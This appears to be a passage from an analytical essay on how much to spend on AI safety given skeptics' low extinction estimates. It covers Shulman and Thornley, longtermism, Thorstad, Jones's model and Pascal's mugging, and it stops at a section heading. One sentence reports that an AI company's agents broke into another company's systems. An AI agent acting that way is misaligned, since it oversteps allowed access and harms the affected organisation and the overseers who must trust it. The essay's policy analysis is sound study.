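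The skeptics' 0.12% probability of extinction by 2100 implies a yearly risk of death of 1.6 per 100,000, less than a sixth of the road rate. An American who accepts their number has much more reason to worry about dying on the road than about extinction from AI. The two risks would be equal if the probability of extinction by 2100 were about 0.8%. Even the skeptics' 1% chance of losing more than 60% of humanity could imply a yearly risk somewhat below the road rate.

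A yearly risk of death as low as 1.6 per 100,000 is a good reason for an individual skeptic not to worry about AI, but a weaker reason for a government to ignore the subject, because governments don't ignore road deaths. Across the US population, that risk is equivalent to about 5,500 deaths a year. At $10 million a life, preventing them all would be worth $55 billion annually.

Yearly averages also hide how differently the deaths from the two risks are distributed. Road deaths are mostly independent of one another, so roughly the same number of people die each year. With the AI risk, by far the most likely outcome is that nobody dies, and the alternative is that nearly everybody dies at once. Insurers can cover car crashes by pooling many separate risks, but pooling doesn't work when all the members would claim together and no insurer would survive to pay.

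It is not obvious how much worse this makes the AI risk. A purely selfish person faces the same chance of death either way, and might even prefer a disaster that leaves no one to grieve. But most people also care about things that outlast them. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) lists things that would end with humanity, such as nations, families, art and science. Someone who values these for their own sake would lose more from human extinction than from 8 billion separate deaths. The value of a statistical life doesn't include that loss, because economists estimate it from the choices people make about their own safety.

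Some lawyers and economists think catastrophic risks call for a different standard. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the regulation of AI, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense" where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability. The second condition does not quite fit a skeptic who puts the probability at 0.12%, although it may fit one who has little confidence in that figure.

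Another weakness of the comparison is that it spreads the risk evenly over 74 years. If the whole 0.12% fell within a single decade, the risk in that decade would be 12 per 100,000 a year, slightly above the road rate, and for the rest of the century it would be zero. The LEAP experts' forecasts suggest some unevenness. Assuming slow progress, their median probability of catastrophe rises by 0.92 percentage points between 2030 and 2050 and by only one point over the following fifty years, so the yearly risk is more than twice as high in the earlier period. A skeptic might reasonably be unworried by the average yearly risk and still want preparations in place before the riskier years.

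### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley apply the value of a statistical life to catastrophes in general. They argue that the United States spends far too little on preventing them, and that this follows from the methods its agencies already use, without any appeal to future generations.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, who gives a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of them. The average American therefore has about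 a 1% chance of dying in one over the next decade. Shulman and Thornley put this at around ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They then price a set of precautions. The most expensive are pandemic preparedness, at about $176 billion over ten years, and a network to monitor wastewater and waterways for new pathogens, at $122 billion. They allow up to $10 billion each for reducing nuclear risk and for AI safety and governance. The total is about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion to be safe.

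Shulman and Thornley assume that all this would lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. On less cautious assumptions, including a risk reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

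The 0.1 points is the weakest number in the calculation. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large number of worlds like ours and to agree that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They do not derive the number from evidence about each precaution. The estimate seems plausible for the package as a whole, but it gives little indication of which precautions would reduce the risk.

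Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to the one usually made by longtermists, who are particularly concerned with the long-run future. If the nonexistence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, almost any sacrifice by the present generation is justified to reduce the risk of extinction slightly. Governments would have reason to build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and to fund them by cutting pensions and medical care. Voters would not tolerate this for long, so Shulman and Thornley conclude that a democratic government can't base its policy on the longtermist argument.

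They think the world would lose little safety by using ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. The most effective precautions already pass that test, and each additional one tends to achieve less because earlier ones have removed part of the risk.

### The same calculation with a skeptic's figure

The best substitute for Ord's 10% is the 1% that the collaboration's skeptics gave for the death of more than 60% of humanity, because 5 billion people is about 60% of the population. With this change, the risk of a global catastrophe from all three sources falls from 17% to about 9% per century. An American's chance of dying in one over the next decade falls from about 1% to 0.5%, which is still four or five times the risk of dying on the roads. Using 0.12% instead barely changes the result, since nearly all the remaining risk comes from pandemics and nuclear war.

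Shulman and Thornley's general conclusion mostly holds despite this. AI safety makes up only about 3% of the cost of their package. Without the AI work, the other precautions would have to remove about an eighth of the risk from pandemics and nuclear war to reduce the total risk by 0.1 percentage points. Most of the pandemic spending also doesn't depend on forecasts of unprecedented disasters. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and calculate that reducing the chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points a year would justify spending up to $32 billion annually.

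No past disaster supports the AI part of the package, so its value depends much more on the skeptic's probability estimate. On Shulman and Thornley's most cautious assumptions, $10 billion of AI safety work pays for itself if it removes about 1/700 of the decade's AI risk as Ord estimates it. If the risk is 1% per century, the work has to remove about 1/65 of the decade's risk. A skeptic who counted only the 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe would need the work to remove 1/14, and might well doubt that it could.

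These figures assume the same risk in every decade. Skeptics who expect powerful AI late in the century would put less of the risk in the next ten years, although research done now might also reduce the later risk.

At the low end of the range, $10 billion of AI spending would cost more than even a perfect remedy would be worth. Thorstad's probability of one in five million implies an expected loss of about 70 American lives, and preventing all of that loss would be worth around $700 million.

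### Adding future people

Counting future people makes all these numbers far larger. In a well-known 2013 version of the calculation, Bostrom imagined a population of one billion living on Earth for another billion years, which comes to 10 million billion (10<sup>16</sup>) lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the probability of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

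In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill estimate around 10<sup>14</sup> future lives if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. The number could reach 10<sup>45</sup> if humanity settles the galaxy and computers can support conscious beings. Greaves and MacAskill note that a 50% chance of no future only halves the expected number of lives, while a small chance of an enormous future can multiply it many times over. The largest scenarios therefore account for most of the expected number, which raises the worry about fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worth giving up for a chance, however tiny, of a large enough one.

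Even without the most exotic scenarios, a skeptic's probability can imply a very large expected loss. With 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, a 0.12% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 120 billion lives, about 12,000 times the expected loss among people now living. Even Thorstad's probability of one in five million implies an expected loss of 20 million lives. An earlier draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, quoted in vmasrani's *Against Longtermism*, supposed that $1 billion could reduce the AI risk by 0.001%. With 10<sup>15</sup> future lives, a $10,000 donation would then save 100,000 lives in expectation. The same sum spent on bed nets saves two or three people from malaria, at Greaves and MacAskill's figure of about $4,000 a life.

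Counting future people also changes which disasters matter most. A catastrophe that killed 60% of humanity would usually leave enough survivors to rebuild, so on this view extinction matters much more than the smaller disasters that account for most of the expected deaths among people alive today. Alexandrie and Eden (2025) dispute this in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*. In standard economic models, the number of children people have depends on their income and wealth, not on population size. If a war destroyed half the people and half the capital, the survivors would be about as rich as before and would have families of the same size, so the population could stay at half of what it would have been. Preventing such a war could be as valuable, in proportion to its size, as preventing extinction.

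### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, but thinks the usual calculations greatly exaggerate how many of them one act of prevention would save. Humanity could avoid extinction from AI in this century and still die out from another danger in a later one.

His simplest model gives each century of human life the same value, *v*, and the same probability of extinction, *r*. If humanity survives the present century, the expected value of that century and everything after it is *v*/*r*. An effort that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so its value is *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, which simplifies to *f* × *v*. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. That is valuable, but far less so than the billion years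 in Bostrom's example.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies the point to Bostrom's calculation. For humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk of extinction would have to stay below about two in a million per century. An apparently tiny improvement in the chance of reaching that future can therefore require a very large reduction in the risk, maintained for ten million centuries by people we have little influence over.

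The effect on the skeptics' number depends on how high they think the other risks of extinction are. Suppose each century contains 10 billion lives. If the total risk of extinction from all causes is 20% per century, removing AI's 0.12 percentage points from this century's risk saves about 60 million lives in expectation. If the total is 3%, it saves 400 million. If AI is the only risk and stays at 0.12% in later centuries, it saves 10 billion. All three figures are far below 120 billion but well above the 10 million expected deaths among the present population.

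So Thorstad's objection is strongest against people who think the world is very dangerous. A skeptic who thinks extinction from any cause is unlikely expects a longer future, and therefore loses more in expectation from each percentage point of risk. Thorstad notes this reversal himself.

Pessimists can avoid this problem by supposing that the danger is temporary. On this view, often traced to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity is passing through a "time of perils" and will be much safer once it has learned to control its new technologies. Surviving the present century would then secure a very long future. Thorstad considers this view poorly supported. *Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that the long-run risk may be much lower than such models assume, and that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain about humanity's distant prospects, whether good or bad. Thorstad has shown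 that the vast totals depend on an assumption about distant centuries, and nobody has much evidence for or against that assumption.

### If future people count for nothing

Some philosophers hold that we have reason to make people's lives good but no reason to create more good lives. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper concedes that extinction would not be so bad on this view. The astronomical number of possible future lives no longer counts, so the reason for treating extinction as far worse than a disaster that kills most people disappears. Shelters that could save only a few thousand people become hard to justify, unless enough citizens are willing to pay for them out of concern for humanity's future.

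The expected loss is still about 10 million lives, or 5 million on the strictest count. Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more to prevent catastrophes also still holds. They calculate that about 80% of the life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans alive in 2025. On their cautious assumptions, those benefits alone are worth $517 billion, still more than the $400 billion cost. Spending on AI safety remains worthwhile for someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% and thinks the research works reasonably well.

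Slowing AI down is harder to justify in these terms. In a 2026 paper that counts only existing people, Bostrom argues that superintelligence might cure disease and aging, and so prevent most of the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur every day. If it raised the average remaining lifetime from 40 years to 1,400, launching it immediately would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below about 97%. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

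On Bostrom's assumptions, a skeptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% should accept only a short delay for more safety. That risk amounts to about ten million expected deaths, roughly the number of people who ordinarily die in two months, so a longer delay could lead to more deaths than it prevented, even if it removed the whole risk. But this argument assumes that AI would end most disease and aging soon after it arrives. Skeptics who doubt that AI could kill everyone because the world changes too slowly have much the same reason to doubt that assumption.

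## How much research funding follows

Eliminating the skeptics' 0.12% risk of extinction would be worth about $4.1 trillion to Americans, but no research program can guarantee that. Funding buys a partial reduction, so two people who agree on the probability of extinction can defend very different budgets if they disagree about the size of that reduction.

### Jones's model

The best-known attempt to calculate the right amount is by the economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* Jones imagines a typical American with income *y*, who spends *x* on reducing the risk of extinction from AI and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. The danger comes once, at the end of a ten-year period. *δ*(*x*) is the risk that remains after spending *x*, and *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life. Future generations count for nothing. The person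 chooses *x* to maximize

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*

where *u* is the utility of consumption and *β* discounts the future by 1% a year. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does the same amount of good whether the person consumes it or spends it on safety:

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *βV*

The left side is the utility the person gives up by not consuming the dollar. The right side is how much the dollar lowers the risk, multiplied by the value of surviving. The equation contains the slope of the risk, *δ*′, but not its level. A 50% risk that money can't reduce justifies no spending, while a 0.1% risk that falls quickly with spending could justify a lot.

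The level matters only because it affects the slope. Jones assumes that

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*<sub>0</sub> + *φδ*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*αx*</sup>

*δ*<sub>0</sub> is the risk with no spending, *φ* is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and *α* is how quickly spending removes it. A program that removes a tenth of the risk takes 0.1 percentage points off a 1% risk but only 0.01 points off a 0.1% risk, so it is worth ten times as much to someone who believes the risk is 1% as to someone who believes it is 0.1%.

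For the baseline, Jones sets the initial risk at 1% and assumes that half of it is removable. He chooses *α* by assuming that spending a year's GDP on the problem would eliminate half of the removable risk, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%. He values a life at $10 million, or about 180 times the average American's annual consumption of $56,000. This falls to about 120 times after discounting and adjusting for the ten years of life that people will have used up before the danger arrives.

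With these numbers, Jones finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing AI risk every year for ten years. At an initial risk of 0.5%, the figure is 8.3%. He also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk (0% to 2%), the portion of it that can be removed, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of the period. The average optimal spending was 8.1% of GDP. In 33% of the simulations it was zero, usually because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

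Jones compares this with COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He has drawn more modest conclusions from the same model. In slides from August 2025, he called it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. In an interview with Stanford's business school, he favored spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026).

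### A mistake in the units

The 15.8% figure cannot be right, given the paper's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of $56,000 every year for ten years costs about $88,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The program would cost $27 million for each life it saved. Even eliminating all the risk that can be removed, which is half the total, would be worth only $50,000 per person.

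The March 2025 version of the paper measures spending against ten years of income but expresses the value of life in multiples of one year's consumption. This makes a life look ten times as valuable as Jones intended. In consistent units, a life is worth about 12 times ten years' consumption, not 120 times.

Only the product of the risk and the value of life affects the result, so dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. With the corrected value of life, the spending that Jones reports for a 1% risk is the right amount for a 10% risk.

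| Extinction risk within ten years | Best annual spending, as published | Best annual spending, consistent units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% of GDP | 0 |
| 5% | Not reported | 8.3% of GDP |
| 10% | Not reported | 15.8% of GDP |

The same correction would lower the 8.1% average and probably reduce the result to zero in most of the simulations. It doesn't affect Jones's simpler point that removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, because that calculation doesn't involve the ten-year period.

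### The skeptic's break-even point

Jones notes that a 0.1% risk would make the best level of spending zero at his baseline. In the model, the first dollar is worth spending only if *α* × *φ* × *δ*<sub>0</sub> × (value of life) is greater than 1, where *δ*<sub>0</sub> is the risk. With the published values, *α* is 6.93, *φ* is 0.5 and the value of life is 122, so the break-even risk is 1 ÷ (6.93 × 0.5 × 122), or 0.24%. In consistent units, it is 2.4%.

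The collaboration skeptics' 0.12% and the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% cover the whole period to 2100, while Jones's threshold is for a single decade. If the risk is the same every year, these estimates work out to about 0.016% and 0.05% per decade, both far below even the mistaken threshold of 0.24%. If the superforecasters expected the whole 0.38% risk to fall within ten years, their estimate would be above 0.24% but still well below the correct threshold of 2.4%.

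This does not show that skeptics should fund nothing, because the break-even point depends on the assumption that spending a year's GDP on safety research would remove half of the removable risk. Nobody has evidence about what $31 trillion of safety research would achieve. The model extrapolates from this guess to much smaller sums, where its exponential curve is almost a straight line. In the model, spending 0.1% of a year's GDP, or about $31 billion, would remove only 0.07% of the removable risk, lowering a risk of 1% to 0.99965%.

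That seems too pessimistic about the first $31 billion. Funders can start with the most promising projects, and some useful work, such as testing whether a model will deceive its users, costs very little compared with national income. If the first $31 billion removed 1% of the removable risk, it would be worth spending for anyone who puts the probability of catastrophe above about 0.18%. For someone who puts it at 0.12%, the money would have to remove about 1.5%.

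### A rule for diminishing returns

The underlying test is whether reducing the risk is worth more than it costs, and applying it doesn't require Jones's curve. If each of 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, the loss from extinction would be $3.4 quadrillion. To break even, an extra $1 billion therefore has to remove at least one part in 3,400 of the risk for someone who puts the probability of extinction at 0.1%, one part in 34,000 for someone who puts it at 1%, and one part in 340,000 for someone who puts it at 10%.

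Each extra billion will usually remove less than the one before. A convenient way to describe this is with an elasticity, *η*, the percentage by which the risk falls when the budget rises by 1%. Suppose the total budget is *B*, the probability is *p* and the value at stake is *W*. Raising the budget by 1% costs 0.01 × *B* and is worth 0.01 × *η* × *p* × *W*. The budget should keep growing until these are equal, which happens at

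*B* = *η* × *p* × *W*

If the elasticity is constant, the right budget is proportional to the probability, so someone who thinks catastrophe is a tenth as likely should spend a tenth as much. Under Jones's exponential curve, spending instead stops below the break-even point, because the curve includes no especially cheap opportunities at the start.

Jones suggests that an elasticity of at least 0.01 is plausible. At 0.01, doubling the budget would remove about 0.7% of the risk. With a 0.12% probability of catastrophe, the rule then gives a total of about $41 billion, or $4 billion a year for a decade. But at a budget of $3 billion a year, Jones's baseline curve has an elasticity of only about 0.0003, roughly a thirtieth as high. A skeptic's budget depends more on which elasticity is closer to the truth than on whether the probability of catastrophe is 0.12% or 0.38%.

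### Criticisms of the model

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari praises the model's boldness but questions whether "investment in AI safety" is well defined. During the pandemic, people knew what they were giving up and which deaths they were trying to prevent, but it is much less clear what money spent on AI safety would pay for.

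Lashkari also doubts that safety spending can be separated from decisions about AI development. Jones takes the arrival of powerful AI as given and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. Many proposed safety measures would also slow development or change its direction. Their cost then includes delayed benefits from AI, which could far exceed the research budget. Their effect on the risk could also be larger.

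Lashkari shares the common doubts about surveys of AI researchers, but an economist who starts with a skeptic's number avoids part of that problem. Lashkari also points out that Jones models a single decision under a known risk, although in practice people would learn more about the danger and could adjust their spending.

*Existential AI risk*, Judith Chevalier's (2025) published comment on the paper, compares Jones's valuation with what governments spend on another threat to humanity, asteroids. By a generous estimate, the United States has spent about $3 billion defending Earth from them. In 2022, NASA showed that it could change an asteroid's path by crashing a spacecraft into it. Chevalier guesses that these efforts halved the risk from dangerous asteroids, which would lower the chance of a collision fatal to the US population by about 12 in a million over ten years. That would save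 about 4,000 American lives in expectation, at a cost of roughly $0.75 million each.

If governments valued protection from AI at the same rate, all the budgets in this section would shrink by a factor of 13. But low spending isn't a strong reason to use the lower value. It may only show that the public finds rare disasters hard to judge, as Chevalier suggests. It could also reflect free-riding. A country that pays to prevent extinction protects everyone else too, so each government has a reason to wait for another to act. Chevalier expects free-riding to be a bigger problem for AI than for asteroids, because countries also stand to profit from developing AI quickly.

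### What funders spend now

Philanthropy is the best-documented part of AI safety spending. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what 13 funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The 2025 figures add up to about $570 million and the 2026 figures to about $1.85 billion. More than half of the 2026 total is from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks.

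Only part of this money is for research. Coefficient's $1 billion covers catastrophic risks in general, and funders also pay for policy work, training programs and events. Manifund warns that many of its numbers are guesses and that it counts some money twice when one funder gives through another. Some of the expected money may arrive late, since the OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million in 2026, had not published a list of its AI grants by November.

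Estimates for companies and governments are much less reliable. *Safety Spending at Scale*, an online compilation, puts leading AI companies' internal safety spending in 2025 at $400 million to $700 million and government spending at $100 million to $200 million. Its estimate for philanthropy that year is $150 million to $250 million, less than half of Manifund's total, so the other figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Together, these sources suggest that the world spent between $1 billion and $1.5 billion on AI safety in 2025 and will spend around $3 billion in 2026.

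Far more money goes to AI development than to AI safety. Lashkari puts AI investment at about 1% of US GDP, or roughly $300 billion a year. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) estimated that the world spent between 100 and 1,000 times as much on AI as on AI safety. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropic donors gave about 20 times as much to climate work in 2023 as to AI safety and security in 2024.

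These ratios are weak evidence that AI safety is underfunded, though they are often used to argue that it is. The size of the AI industry may affect the level of danger, but it doesn't determine how much risk another dollar of research would remove. Proposals to give safety a fixed share of AI budgets have the same weakness. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites two: OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of the computing power it had secured, and a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets. A skeptic would need to know what the money would achieve before agreeing to either share.

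### How much money the field can use

Funding could soon increase greatly. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects wealth from AI companies to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public, and most of the money would probably go to other causes.

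Research needs people as well as money, and new researchers need experienced ones to supervise them. It also needs problems on which researchers can tell whether they are making progress, and there are a limited number of these. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models what would happen if donations grew faster than the field. In its main scenario, $6.84 billion a year becomes available in 2028, but the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion of it. The field doesn't catch up until 2033, and by then about $20 billion has been delayed or put to other uses.

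The exact limit is doubtful, because Manifund's funders already expect to give twice $0.92 billion in 2026. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since PierreChuzeville counts only $0.22 billion of AI safety philanthropy in 2025. But Manifund's total more than tripled in one year, so either the field can grow faster than the model assumes or donors have begun to fund weaker projects.

Coefficient Giving provides some evidence of weaker projects. It says it can usually recommend projects to other donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones its main donor funds. An organization that wants more donors has a reason to say this, but one would also expect such a gap if the largest funder had already paid for the best work it could fund.

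The people who choose grants are scarce too. One fund in Manifund's list expects to give away $40 million this year with about one full-time employee. Another, for research on AI systems that accept correction from humans, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round, though the number of applicants doesn't show how many had good ideas. Berger says the American and British AI safety institutes have also struggled to keep their staff.

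Safety research could spend more money on computing power without hiring many more people, but this has its own drawbacks. Gan models an AI company that can take extra computing power for safety either from its customers or from research on more capable systems. Taking it from customers reduces their current services, while taking it from capability research delays better ones. A company's safety budget can therefore understate what other people give up for the work.

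### Whether safety research lowers the risk

Gan's results depend on a very optimistic view of safety research. If AI companies diverted about two months' worth of customer services to safety over 18 months, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51%. In both cases the underlying hazard falls by about half. In Jones's baseline, spending an entire year of GDP removes only a quarter of the risk. Both economists had to assume, rather than measure, how well safety research works, and their assumptions are extremely far apart.

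Direct evidence that research lowers the risk is hard to get, because no one can observe a fall in the probability of an event that has never happened. Researchers can show that they have found a dangerous behavior or made a model easier to monitor. In 2026, for example, a researcher from Redwood Research and two colleagues from METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's AI agents had broken into another company's systems. Redwood had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The investigation was useful, and governments hadn't done it, but it is hard to say whether it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by one part in a hundred or one part in a million.

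Safety research might also increase the risk by speeding up AI development, which is a separate danger from the one Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne describe. Gan notes that legitimate safety work can also make AI systems more capable, and that outsiders have trouble telling safety research from capabilities research.

Such doubts reduce the budget but may not eliminate it. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 30% chance that safety research has an elasticity of 0.01, a 50% chance that it does nothing and a 20% chance that it backfires by the same amount. The expected elasticity is 0.3 × 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.001, so the right budget is a tenth of what it would be if the research certainly worked. If the skeptic thinks harm is at least as likely as benefit, the right budget is zero, whatever the probability of catastrophe. Such a skeptic might still pay for particular projects that are unlikely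 to backfire, such as tests that can lead a company to delay a release.

### Budgets for three probabilities

The table applies the rule for diminishing returns to a government that pays up to $10 million for each American life saved and spreads the total over ten years. The lower elasticity, 0.001, is for someone who has serious doubts about safety research, and the higher, 0.01, is Jones's.

| Probability of extinction | Annual budget if doubling it removes 0.07% of the risk | Annual budget if doubling it removes 0.7% of the risk |
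|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.34 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 1% | $3.4 billion | $34 billion |
| 10% | $34 billion | $340 billion |

Someone who puts the probability at 0.1% could defend a budget between about a tenth of current world spending and slightly more than current spending. That person could have argued more easily in 2025 than now that AI safety was underfunded. Someone who puts it at 1% could think that current spending is about right or that it should be ten times as high. At 10%, even the lower budget is about ten times current spending, and the higher one is about 1% of American GDP.

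These budgets count only American lives. Valuing each life elsewhere at a tenth of the American figure would more than triple them. But the budgets should be about a seventh as large if the probability covers the whole period to 2100 and research done now would be useless after ten years. Discounting would reduce them further.

The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration fit the 1% row better than the 0.1% row, because they see a 1% chance that more than 60% of humanity will die. If safety research reduces that risk as well as the risk of extinction, their estimates support a budget of roughly $2 billion to $20 billion a year. The field probably couldn't use $20 billion well yet, so a skeptic who wanted to spend that much would first have to train researchers and supervisors.

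## Whether the argument rests on probabilities too small to count

The AI safety budgets above come from multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss. Many people distrust that step because they have seen it lead to absurd conclusions, a problem usually called "Pascal's mugging." They can agree that the chance of an existential catastrophe is 0.12% and that the loss would be immense, and still refuse to spend anything.

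### The wager and the mugging

The name goes back to the mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that a person unsure whether God exists should bet on belief. Petra Kosonen (2022) quotes his reasoning in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so if heaven is infinitely valuable, even a near-certain atheist should believe. The usual reply is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven. Each offers an infinite expected reward, so the calculation gives no reason to choose one over another.

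This reply doesn't help against a finite promise. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill a finite but almost inconceivably large number of people. Multiplying that number by a decimal with as many zeros before its final 1 as the Bible has letters would barely reduce it.

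Let *N* be the payoff the stranger promises and *p*(*N*) the probability that he can and will deliver it, so the offer is worth *p*(*N*) × *N*. If the probability falls at least as fast as the payoff grows, a bigger promise is worth no more than a smaller one. Sensible people treat most extravagant offers this way. A saver might trust a bank that promises 4% interest and walk away from one that promises 4,000%. The problem arises when the payoff grows faster than the probability falls. If the stranger makes his promise a thousand times larger and the listener's probability drops only tenfold, the offer is worth a hundred times as much as before. He can repeat this until the offer outweighs anything else the listener cares about.

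Yudkowsky feared that a perfectly logical reasoner would be vulnerable to this. One common way to formalize Occam's razor assigns a lower probability to a hypothesis the longer its shortest description is. But a few extra symbols can turn a large number into a vastly larger one, so the payoff can grow far faster than the probability falls. Yudkowsky had no solution, and he presented the case as a puzzle about rational choice, not as advice to pay.

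Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the puzzle into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet and offers to repay ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance of that at one in a thousand. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, Pascal still refuses, because the mugger probably doesn't have that much money and so is much less likely to be telling the truth. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is almost 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

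Pascal loses when he commits to a single probability for every possible promise, because the promised payoff can then grow while the probability stays fixed.

The argument from a skeptic's own number avoids this flaw if it counts only people now alive. The skeptic chooses the probability, and nobody can raise the loss above about 8 billion lives. At Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion, the expected loss would be less than a millionth of a life, and no one would have reason to act on it.

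### Fanaticism and the cost of rejecting it

Most people who read about the mugging conclude that something must be wrong with trading a sure good for a tiny chance of a huge one. They are rejecting fanaticism, which Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines as the view that for any probability *ε* above zero and any value *v*, there is some larger value *V* such that getting *V* with probability *ε* is better than getting *v* for certain.

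In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets, which would certainly save one child's life, or on research into an exotic form of matter that might, if the universe has the right structure, support blissful minds forever. The chance that the donation makes this happen could be one in 10<sup>100</sup>. Anyone who maximizes expected value and thinks that twice as many good lives are always twice as good has to fund the research and let the child die.

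*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is harder than it seems to reject gambles on tiny chances of enormous payoffs. In its example, a dying woman holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he then offers a hundred years at 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.998. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by a tenth of a percent, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 trades she has a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that works less than once in 10<sup>21</sup> tries, and she dies that night. To avoid ending up with that ticket, she would have had to refuse at least one trade, even though each seemed worth taking.

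Someone who thinks she shouldn't end up with the last ticket can object in two ways. She can say that at some point in the series no prize, however large, would make up for a 0.1% drop in the odds, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Or she can say that every trade was an improvement and yet the last ticket is worse than the first. That means giving up transitivity, the principle that a chain of improvements must end with something better than it started with. Accepting the last ticket is recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. Every theory of risky choice is timid, reckless or non-transitive.

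The most natural defense of timidity is that value has an upper limit, so each extra happy life adds less than the one before. But then the value of saving people in the future depends on how many happy people have already lived, including in ancient Egypt. An official would have to consult an Egyptologist before deciding whether to take a long shot on behalf of future generations. Wilkinson thinks this is worse than fanaticism, and in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* he defends the argument against more recent objections.

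Recklessness is no easier to accept. Beckstead and Thomas show that under a reckless theory, any chance of an infinite payoff is better than any finite good, which brings back Pascal's original wager. They also argue that a person who is unsure which theory is right, and who handles that doubt by maximizing expected utility, will end up reckless if they give recklessness any credence.

Philosophers disagree about what to do as probabilities approach zero, but a skeptic who is deciding about AI doesn't need to wait for them to settle it. Even someone who won't chase tiny chances of enormous payoffs can pay to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, just as people buy fire insurance.

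### Matthews's complaint

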